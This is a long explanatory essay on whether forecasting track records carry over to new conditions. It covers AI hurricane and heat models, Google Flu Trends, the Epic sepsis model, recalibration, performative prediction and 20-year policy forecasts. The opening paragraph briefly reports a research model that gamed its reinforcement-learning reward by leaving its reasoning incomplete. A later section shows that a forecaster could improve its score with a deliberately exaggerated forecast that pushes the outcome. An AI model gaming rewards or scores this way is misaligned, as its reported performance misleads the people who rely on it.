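Outcomes can also train a model to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models pairs of ideas for improving AI systems and asked which had performed better on a particular benchmark. A small model trained directly on the correct answers, without writing any reasoning, was right 77.1% of the time. With reasoning and reinforcement learning, it was right 71.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no special training, was right 61.1% of the time. The main test ideas dated from the same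 years as the training ideas, so the test measured accuracy on unseen cases more than the ability to forecast future ones. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of good reasoning, it found ways to earn the reward while leaving its reasoning incomplete.

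## Does a good record carry over to new conditions?

A track record shows how accurate a forecaster was under past conditions, and that accuracy can fall when conditions change. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift, meaning that the new cases differ from those used to build or test the model. Weather forecasters handle it better than forecasters in most other fields, because new measurements arrive every day and issuing a forecast does not change the weather.

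### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre and the strength of its winds, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare these forecasts with a reconstruction of each storm's actual path and strength. They also score forecasts from a simple program, CLIPER5, which uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. If CLIPER5 does unusually badly, that season's storms were probably hard to forecast.

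The center's forecasters first used AI models in real time in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles.

| Horizon | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
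|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

CLIPER5's three-day track forecasts in the Atlantic were off by 293.5 miles. The official forecasts' error was 72% smaller, and that of DeepMind's model was 77% smaller. DeepMind's model did less well on wind speed. Its average three-day error in the Atlantic was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecasts'. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecasts.

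The five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so the official forecasts' small lead at that range could easily be luck. The official forecasters could also consult DeepMind's model, so the comparison measures whether they improved on the guidance they had. They didn't improve on it for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead.

The 2025 season also tested a backtest result on live forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of one day. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model's three-day error of 66.5 miles was close to the conventional European model's two-day error of 65.2 miles. In the eastern Pacific, the gain was more than a day. Compared with the official forecasts, the gain was closer to half a day.

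Conditions in 2026 were quite different. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, left the Atlantic with one hurricane instead of the usual seven and made the Pacific busier than average. DeepMind's model kept its lead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to September 6 its five-day track forecasts across both oceans were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its wind speed forecasts were equally accurate. DeepMind had upgraded the model in the meantime, so the two seasons are evidence about its development programme more than about any single version of the model.

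AI models have forecast some storms better than traditional models and others worse. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while two leading physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that before the February blizzard, a traditional US model consistently predicted a major snowstorm while the AI systems were less certain. Many forecasters reasonably discounted the traditional model because it was alone in its forecast and had a doubtful record, but the major snowstorm it predicted did occur.

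Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes between updates, which matters to users. DeepMind's model had the most accurate track for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts changed much more from one update to the next than the official ones did. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

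A model that predicts one quantity well can predict another badly. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but underestimated storm strength so badly that it did worse than a simple rule based on past storms. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in a backtest on 2025 storms. According to Local 10, the correction so far applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the ensemble, the set of slightly different runs that professional forecasters rely on.

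### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they might be expected to fail on record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models on the weather of 2020. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, counting each place and time at which the temperature or wind went beyond anything recorded there in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017.

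Most of the AI models had smaller errors than the European centre's physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast horizon. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Developers had trained those AI models to give the single number with the smallest average squared error, which is the mean of the possible outcomes. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, that number is 35, which is 5 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40, however good the model is. A single run of a physics-based model follows one possible course of the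 weather, so its forecast isn't an average of the possible outcomes.

Wessel and colleagues compared how well ensembles, which give probabilities, forecast heat in 2022. DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than the European physics-based ensemble when forecasting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

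A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved the Brier score for records by 14%, so a correction fitted in one period did help in another. But the ensemble went from predicting too few records to predicting about 39% too many. The correction's formula suited ordinary days better than extremes.

The result depends on which data are used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather. One contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against the reconstruction with fewer records, the AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse on some scores. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but about half of the station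 records were hotter than any of WeatherNext 2's runs.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the reply. It used a score designed to compare the two types of model fairly, and found that GraphCast, one of the models Zhang and colleagues had tested, beat the physics-based model on every kind of record examined. For heat, the evidence now favours AI models that give probabilities. But Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and they leave open whether such models can predict rarer events, such as extreme rain, beyond the historical range.

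### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had an excellent record before it failed. Starting in 2008, it used Google searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the official figures came out. *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the developers screened 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best tracked the official figures. On weeks they had held back for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with those figures.

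Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the normal season, and Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the revised system's estimates were later too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from official figures that were already weeks old. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

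The searches therefore still contained useful information, but the link between searching and illness had changed. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search page, such as suggesting related searches, led more healthy people to search for flu terms. With 50 million candidates, some searches had probably also matched past flu seasons by chance, or because they were popular every winter. Google added official data to the model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

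The developers could have caught the drift much sooner. The official figures arrived every week, and ten straight weeks of overestimates are hard to explain by chance, even allowing for errors that persist from one week to the next.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model to alert doctors to patients who were likely to develop sepsis. Epic had built the model using data from about 405,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model reportedly scored the first higher 76% to 83% of the time.

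In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked whether a sepsis model's record carried over to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert level they tested, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

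Much of the gap may come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. Adding scores from the first three hours after onset raised the figure to 80%, within Epic's range. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent predictive accuracy may have come from doctors who had already recognised the illness. This resembles temporal leakage in a backtest, and it would have produced a disappointing result even if the Michigan patients had been just like those in Epic's data.

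In 2022 Epic changed the model's definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has a new model that needs a new test.

### Which changes recalibration can repair

Suppose a model correctly gives patients with normal blood pressure a 10% chance of sepsis and those with low blood pressure a 40% chance. If conditions change, the developer's response should depend on what changed.

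The only change may be in which patients the hospital admits. If the share with low blood pressure rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate of sepsis rises from 13% to 25%, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.105 to 0.165. The forecast probabilities are all still correct, so adjusting them in response to the worse score would make them less accurate.

If sepsis becomes more common for a reason the model's inputs don't capture, such as a new infection, all the forecasts will be too low. Suppose the odds of sepsis double for every patient. Forecasts of 10% and 40% should then be 18% and 57%. Recalibration can correct this error completely because doubling the odds adds the same amount, ln 2, to the correct log-odds for every patient.

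The link between the sign and the illness may also change. Suppose doctors start giving many patients a drug that lowers blood pressure, and afterwards 20% of patients develop sepsis whether or not their blood pressure is low. Recalibration can change both forecasts to 20%, which matches the outcomes but doesn't help doctors decide whom to examine first. The developer has to retrain the model with another sign.

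A change in measurement can look like a change in the patients. If new equipment reads blood pressure too low, some healthy patients will move into the low-pressure group, and a smaller share of that group will develop sepsis. Recalibration would lower the 40% forecast, but correcting the readings is better because it again separates the healthy patients from those whose pressure is actually low. If the hospital changes its definition of sepsis instead, recalibration will make the forecasts agree with the new records, whether or not the new definition is better.

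Several of these changes often happen at once. Changes in both the searchers and the search page probably made Google Flu Trends less accurate. Combining its estimates with recent official figures continuously recalibrated them and removed about half of the error, even though no one knew its exact cause.

### Monitoring a model in use

A hospital can monitor the model's inputs, such as age and blood pressure, or compare its forecasts with outcomes. Changes in the inputs show up within days, but they may be harmless, as in the example of the different patients. If the link between signs and illness changes, the inputs may still look normal.

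Outcomes are better evidence but take longer to collect. If a model predicts a 20% risk for patients whose true rate has risen to 30%, the hospital needs outcomes from about 140 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At ten patients a week, collecting them takes more than three months.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring data for shifts and updating the model in response. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths in hospital. Some changes, such as moving a model to a different type of hospital, made its predictions worse. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the Covid-19 pandemic.

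That study used old records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. Once doctors do, the outcomes partly reflect the model's influence, and updating the model on them can make it worse. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They retrained a model once on patients whose doctors had heeded its warnings. It still caught 90% of the deaths but gave many more false alarms. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%.

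### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A correct forecast can look wrong when people act on it. Suppose 30% of a group of patients will die if untreated and 10% if treated, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is at least 20%. If the model forecasts a 30% risk for the group, the doctors treat everyone and 10% die, so the forecast looks three times too high even though it was correct for untreated patients.

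Retraining on these outcomes lowers the forecast to 10%. The doctors then stop treating the group, 30% die, and the next retraining raises the forecast back to 30%. The model keeps alternating between the two forecasts, and each is wrong while doctors use it.

Other forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

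The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the true probability of the outcome. If it does, a forecaster may be able to improve its score by issuing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that after a forecast of p, it comes up heads with probability

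q = 0.70 + 0.25 × (p − 0.50).

With a neutral forecast of 50%, the chance of heads is 70%, so a developer trains the model to forecast 70%. The new forecast raises the chance to 75%. Retraining the model to forecast 75% raises the chance to 76.25%. With further rounds, the forecast approaches 76.7%, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap.

A forecast of 76.7% equals the true probability it produces, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning that the model is already the best fit to the data that arise while people use it. Its expected Brier score here is 0.179. A forecast of 90% does better, at 0.170, although the true chance is then only 80%. The exaggeration adds 0.01 to the score through miscalibration, but it also pushes the coin towards heads, which lowers the score by more because the result is easier to predict.

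### When retraining reaches a stable point

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change slightly. γ is a minimum for how sharply the training error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. For retraining to converge, the model's effect on the data has to be weak compared with how strongly the data determine a single best model. Retraining converges for the coin because a change of 10 percentage points in the forecast moves the true chance by only 2.5 points.

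The treatment example fails the condition because a small change in the model, such as moving a forecast from 19% to 21%, changes the treatment of the whole group. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees convergence if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. This exception matters because decisions based on a cut-off are common in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

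Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle down even when the model's influence is strong, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Suppose that

watch time = quality + 1.5 × prediction.

For a video with a quality of 1, an initial prediction of 1 leads to a watch time of 2.5. Fitting the model to that result raises the prediction to 2.5, which leads to a watch time of 4.75, and both keep growing without limit. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions during training. If the penalty halves each newly fitted prediction, the prediction settles at 2.

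The actual watch time is then 4, twice the prediction. The predictions rank videos correctly by quality, which may be enough for a video site, but the predicted watch times are wrong. An AI forecaster that has to state probabilities would still need to correct for its own influence.

### Accurate and harmful

A model can reach a stable point, be perfectly calibrated and still do great harm. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain tumour survive with a demanding treatment and 10% without it. Doctors used to treat everyone, so a model trained on their records predicts 40% survival. A hospital then withholds the treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%, judging that it would probably be futile.

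Now only 10% survive. Retraining lowers the prediction to 10%, the hospital continues to withhold the treatment, and the model has reached its stable point. Its expected Brier score is 0.09, which is better than the 0.24 for a correct forecast of 40% when everyone is treated, but 300 more patients in every 1,000 die.

The hospital confused a low chance of survival with a small benefit from treatment. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can accurately separate survivors from non-survivors after its introduction and still have made patients worse off. The paper also proves that a model that is equally well calibrated before and after its introduction has not changed the outcomes of the patients it describes, so it hasn't improved decisions. Constant calibration is therefore the wrong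 target for a model meant to guide treatment. The hospital needs to compare survival when doctors use the model with survival when they don't.

### Withholding some forecasts at random

A direct way to test this is to hide the forecast from doctors for some randomly chosen patients. If doctors treat those patients as they did before they had the model, about 40% of them will survive, compared with 10% of the others. In a hidden group of 50, about 20 will survive where the model predicts five, a difference far too large to be luck. *Optimal Sizing of a Holdout Set for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes also keeping such a group for retraining, because the model hasn't influenced those patients' outcomes.

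Hiding a useful warning leads to avoidable deaths. In the earlier example, where treatment cuts deaths from 30% to 10%, hiding the warning for 50 patients would cause about ten extra deaths if their doctors had no other reason to treat them. The case for withholding forecasts is therefore strongest when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. A hospital group can also introduce the model at one hospital after another, in random order, to get a comparison without permanently denying anyone the forecast. The comparison gets weaker over time, because doctors who have used the model may remember what they learned from it when they can't see its forecasts.

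Hardt offers a way to measure a forecast's influence on the outcome without withholding any forecasts. The method compares three successive versions of a model, assuming that conditions are otherwise constant and that the influence is proportional to the forecast's size. The coin forecasts went from 70% to 75% to 76.25%. The second change is a quarter of the first, so any change in the forecast shifts the outcome by a quarter as much. The developer can then calculate the 70% chance under a neutral forecast. Hardt acknowledges that the calculation fails if conditions drift between versions, and such drift is usually why developers retrain.

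Public forecasts of political events are harder to test this way, because a published probability reaches everyone. An organisation could publish its forecasts for some randomly chosen questions and keep the rest sealed until the questions resolve, but this would require many fairly similar events. Xu and colleagues list the feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the unsolved problems for forecasters built on language models.

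The track records of AI forecasters contain little evidence about how forecasts hold up when people act on them, because few people have acted on tournament or benchmark forecasts. If Nigeria's government had read a 72% forecast of a lecturers' strike and settled in time to prevent it, the forecast would have been the most useful one in the set but would have received the same poor score of 0.52.

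## Why are predictions about long-run social outcomes hard to validate?

Suppose a state government plans to cut class sizes for ten-year-olds in 2027, and an AI forecaster gives a 70% chance that the reform will raise those pupils' average earnings in 2047 by at least $1,000 a year. Governments need forecasts like this more than answers to most tournament questions, but they are much harder to check.

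The outcome in 2047 will provide some evidence about the 2027 system, but that evidence will apply to the system in use by then only if both have the same faults. If the developer then finds a fault and corrects it, the first 20-year test of the correction will finish in 2067.

### How slowly a 20-year record grows

Making more forecasts adds less evidence when the periods they cover overlap. Suppose that every year from 2027 to 2046, a system forecasts whether that year's ten-year-olds in each of 50 countries will earn more than a certain amount 20 years later. By 2066 it will have 1,000 forecasts with outcomes. But the periods 2027–2047 and 2028–2048 share 19 years, and a deep recession in 2047 could affect the outcomes of all 20 forecasts for a country.

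If the errors come from independent shocks of equal size each year, the errors of two forecasts made k years apart for the same country have a correlation of 1 − k/20. These correlations add up to 267 over all 400 pairings of the 20 forecasts, including each forecast with itself. The 20 forecasts are therefore equivalent to 400/267, or about 1.5, independent ones.

Countries also share shocks, such as pandemics and financial crises. If the correlation between countries is only 0.1, 50 countries provide about as much evidence as 8.5 independent ones, by the same formula as for related tournament questions.

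| Assumption | Independent cases by 2066 |
|---|---|
| All forecasts are independent | 1,000 |
| Periods overlap, countries are unrelated | 75 |
| Periods overlap, countries have a correlation of 0.1 | 13 |

*Foresight Arena* estimated that detecting a Brier score improvement of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts. At the rate in the last row, collecting that many would take more than 800 years. Adding another 150 countries would only raise the total in 2066 from 13 to 14. Forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as crime or life expectancy, would add more independent cases, but a system could do well on those and still be wrong about schools.

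### Deciding what happened

People may still disagree after 20 years about whether a forecast came true. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

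Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers found two sources to check it against, but the sources' figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and older.

Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Muehlhauser found few cases in which anyone had made a simple forecast for comparison or planned to check the results. Developers can avoid these faults in new forecasts, but they can't guarantee that a statistics office will still publish the same earnings figures in 2047.

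Democratic decline is harder to measure than earnings. Since 2017, Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists and the American public to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that Democrats gave an average rating of 50 in July 2026, down 12 points from 62 in the surveys taken during 2024. But when Democrats looked back in July 2026, they rated 2024 at only 52, which implies a decline of just 2 points.

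Experts also disagree about how democratic the US is now. In the same survey, 55% of 568 political scientists said the US had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41% said its elections were unfair and its checks weak. A forecast made in 2026 about democracy in 2046 therefore has to specify how democracy will be measured, and critics may still reject that measure once the result is known.

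### The policy nobody tried

The class-size forecast is also hard to validate because it predicts an effect. Suppose the pupils earn an average of $52,000 in 2047. The effect of the reform is the difference between that figure and what the same pupils would have earned in larger classes, which nobody can observe. Pupils in a neighbouring state that kept larger classes may average $50,000, but the $2,000 difference could also come from a new industry, or from whatever made the first state willing to spend more on schools.

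If the government chooses by lottery which pupils get smaller classes, the other pupils show roughly what would have happened without the reform. The difference between the groups is still only an estimate. If earnings have a standard deviation of $30,000 and each group has 1,000 pupils, the margin of error for that difference is about $2,600. A measured gain of $2,000 then wouldn't establish that the true gain was above $1,000. With 10,000 pupils in each group, the margin falls to about $830, and the same measured gain would establish it.

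Most large policies aren't assigned by lottery, so there is no randomly chosen comparison group to show what would have happened without them. A forecaster can predict the result of each choice, but can check only the prediction for the choice that is made. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's experts predicted that US democracy would rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won the 2028 presidential election, 67 if a Republican without Donald Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement won. If a Democrat wins and the rating is 72, the experts will look accurate, even if the rating would also have been 72 under a Republican.

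The 23-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts may not be a forecast of the election's effect, because conditions that help a Democrat win, such as courts that protect voting rights, might also raise the rating no matter who became president.

### Experts' forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Political experts have a longer record than AI forecasters. In the Expert Political Judgment project, which Tetlock reported in 2005, experts had trouble beating people from other fields and simple extrapolation. The project is often cited as proof that experts can't predict more than a few years ahead, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The project didn't find that experts were no better than chance, and it had no data that could settle whether forecasting beyond five years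 is futile.

The project had also collected some forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score them. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

Across all horizons, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. The specialists also beat a forecast that used the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

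The statistics overstate the strength of the nuclear result. The main test treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, but only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The test counted Pakistan five times. Also, only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists. The specialists probably knew which countries to worry about, but three events are too few to show how reliable their probabilities were.

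A single event could also reverse the ranking. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. None was used, so the specialists have the better score. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists' combined Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

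Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. So their study shows that some 25-year political forecasts can beat a base rate, but not how common such subjects are.

Forecasts of social trends have been tested on a larger scale over a shorter period. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a research group led by Igor Grossmann, describes two tournaments in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In the first, 86 teams forecast up to 12 monthly US measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, for the year from May 2020. The study compared their forecasts with the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which assumes that future changes will resemble past ones.

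The teams did significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 measures. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams had six more months of data and beat all three on five measures, but their errors on polarization were about twice as large as the trend line's. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, which suggests luck had a lot to do with winning.

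The first year of Covid-19 was unusually hard to forecast, and a 12-month test provides little direct evidence about 20-year forecasts. But the teams included people who had published on the subjects they were forecasting, so being able to explain past changes evidently doesn't guarantee better forecasts than a trend line.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested a theory of opinion change on 60 survey questions from 2021. The theory's average squared error was 29.7, better than a benchmark's 32.7 but no better than the error from extending past trends, which was also 29.7. The theory and the trend extension might give very different forecasts for 2041, and the 2021 results can't show which to trust.

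### Predicting individual lives

There are only about 200 countries, but a study can follow thousands of people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict what had happened to 15-year-olds and their families. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, competing teams had up to 12,942 pieces of information from between the child's birth and age nine.

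The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a layoff or job training. To build their models, they also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. This made the task easier than a real forecast, for which no such outcomes would exist yet.

The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect predictions. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average every time.

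A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a closely related measure, at age nine. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

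expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose a group of children with identical records have an average grade of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The irreducible error is 0.6² = 0.36, the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.40. A perfect model using the same records would still have an error of 0.36.

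The interviews revealed several reasons why children with similar records had different grades. One girl's father died after the last survey available to the models, her mother became depressed, and the girl struggled at school. A boy who attended an online school spent one term in the basement playing video games. His average that term was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother ended the arrangement. Another girl had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most negative option available but didn't convey that the two physically fought.

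These stories show how errors can arise, but not how much of the total error each cause explains. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately chose many children whose outcomes the best model had predicted badly, and people explaining a bad year afterwards may give too much weight to its most memorable event.

Data on more people reduces the learning error, while more variables can reduce the irreducible error by separating people who previously looked identical, but they also give the model more to learn. With 1,000 variables, a model that allows for every pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the contest provided the grades of only 2,121 children for training.

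Dutch population registers largely remove the problem of small samples. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports on a contest to predict who would have a child within three years, with data on 4 million people for training and another million for testing. The entries ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to a fine-tuned language model and life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events.

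In the register data, 15% of people had a child. The best model identified 64% of them, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct. Its overall accuracy was about 87%, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child. It was much better at finding future parents than a simple demographic model was.

The same contest had a second part based on a survey, which covered far fewer people than the registers but asked about many more things. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) calls the survey data "wide" and the register data "long". The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it picked out did have one. Since it had fewer cases to learn from, its advantage may come from questions about things that registers don't record, such as people's plans. The comparison isn't exact, because the two samples contained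 different people and teams could enter the survey part five times but the register part only once.

To get more out of small surveys, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) write people's life events out as text in *LifeSentence* and use them to train a language model with 24 billion weights, which can also draw on what it learned in its original training. They suggest using the model to explore how an early life might lead to a particular outcome in old age. Even if the model's ordinary predictions proved accurate, nobody could check its account of a life that no one has lived.

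### AI forecasts of threats to US democracy

AI forecasters have begun to answer political questions with horizons of two years or more, but most of the outcomes aren't known yet. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and Metaculus launched 39 questions about specific threats to US democracy, such as mass pardons of the president's allies. Each question is asked once for 2025–2026 and once for 2027–2028. In summer 2026, Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts with those of systems from three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

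For 2027–2028, the crowd's forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the median of the three AI forecasts. Part of this came from events that had already happened in 2025–2026 and that most forecasters expected to happen again. On the remaining questions the correlation was 0.65. The AI systems and the crowd may also have relied on the same news and made the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. On some questions they disagreed widely:

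| Event in 2027–2028 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president's net worth reaches four times its level before taking office | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| The president or another official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| At least ten of the president's associates receive pardons or shorter sentences | 95% | 71% | 73% | 95% |
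| Two or more losing candidates in competitive races refuse to concede | 27% | 48% | 23% | 55% |

For 2025–2026, the correlation was only 0.30, mainly because forecasters disagreed about whether past events met the questions' criteria. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. Bright Line Watch didn't think Preseen's evidence was enough to settle the question. On another question, Preseen and FutureSearch were right that a recently retired vice admiral's run for Congress already counted as a senior military leader joining an election campaign. The crowd still gave it a 7% chance when Metaculus resolved the question Yes.

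Metaculus annulled a question about company mergers after AI systems found examples that exposed faults in its wording. The question was less than a year old and came with detailed rules. Over 20 years, more situations will probably arise that a question's writers didn't foresee.

The results so far can't show who is more accurate. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 remaining questions for 2025–2026 had resolved Yes. The others can't resolve No until the end of the year unless the event becomes impossible. A forecaster who gave 100% to every threat would therefore have a perfect score on the resolved questions.

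The questions for 2027–2028 will be a better test, but they all concern the same country over the same two years, so a change in how the administration treats the courts could decide several at once. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts are from June 16 and the crowd's are from August 11, so the crowd also had eight more weeks of news.

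Bright Line Watch's work also shows that correcting forecasts requires a track record. Its experts have been too pessimistic in the past, so it recalibrates their forecasts of whether an event will happen. It also asked them what would follow if the event did happen. For example, they gave a 79% chance that an announced investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician would lead to charges, and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. Bright Line Watch suspects these forecasts are also too pessimistic, but it can't correct them because it has no earlier forecasts of this kind to compare with outcomes.

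### Limits in the world and limits in the data

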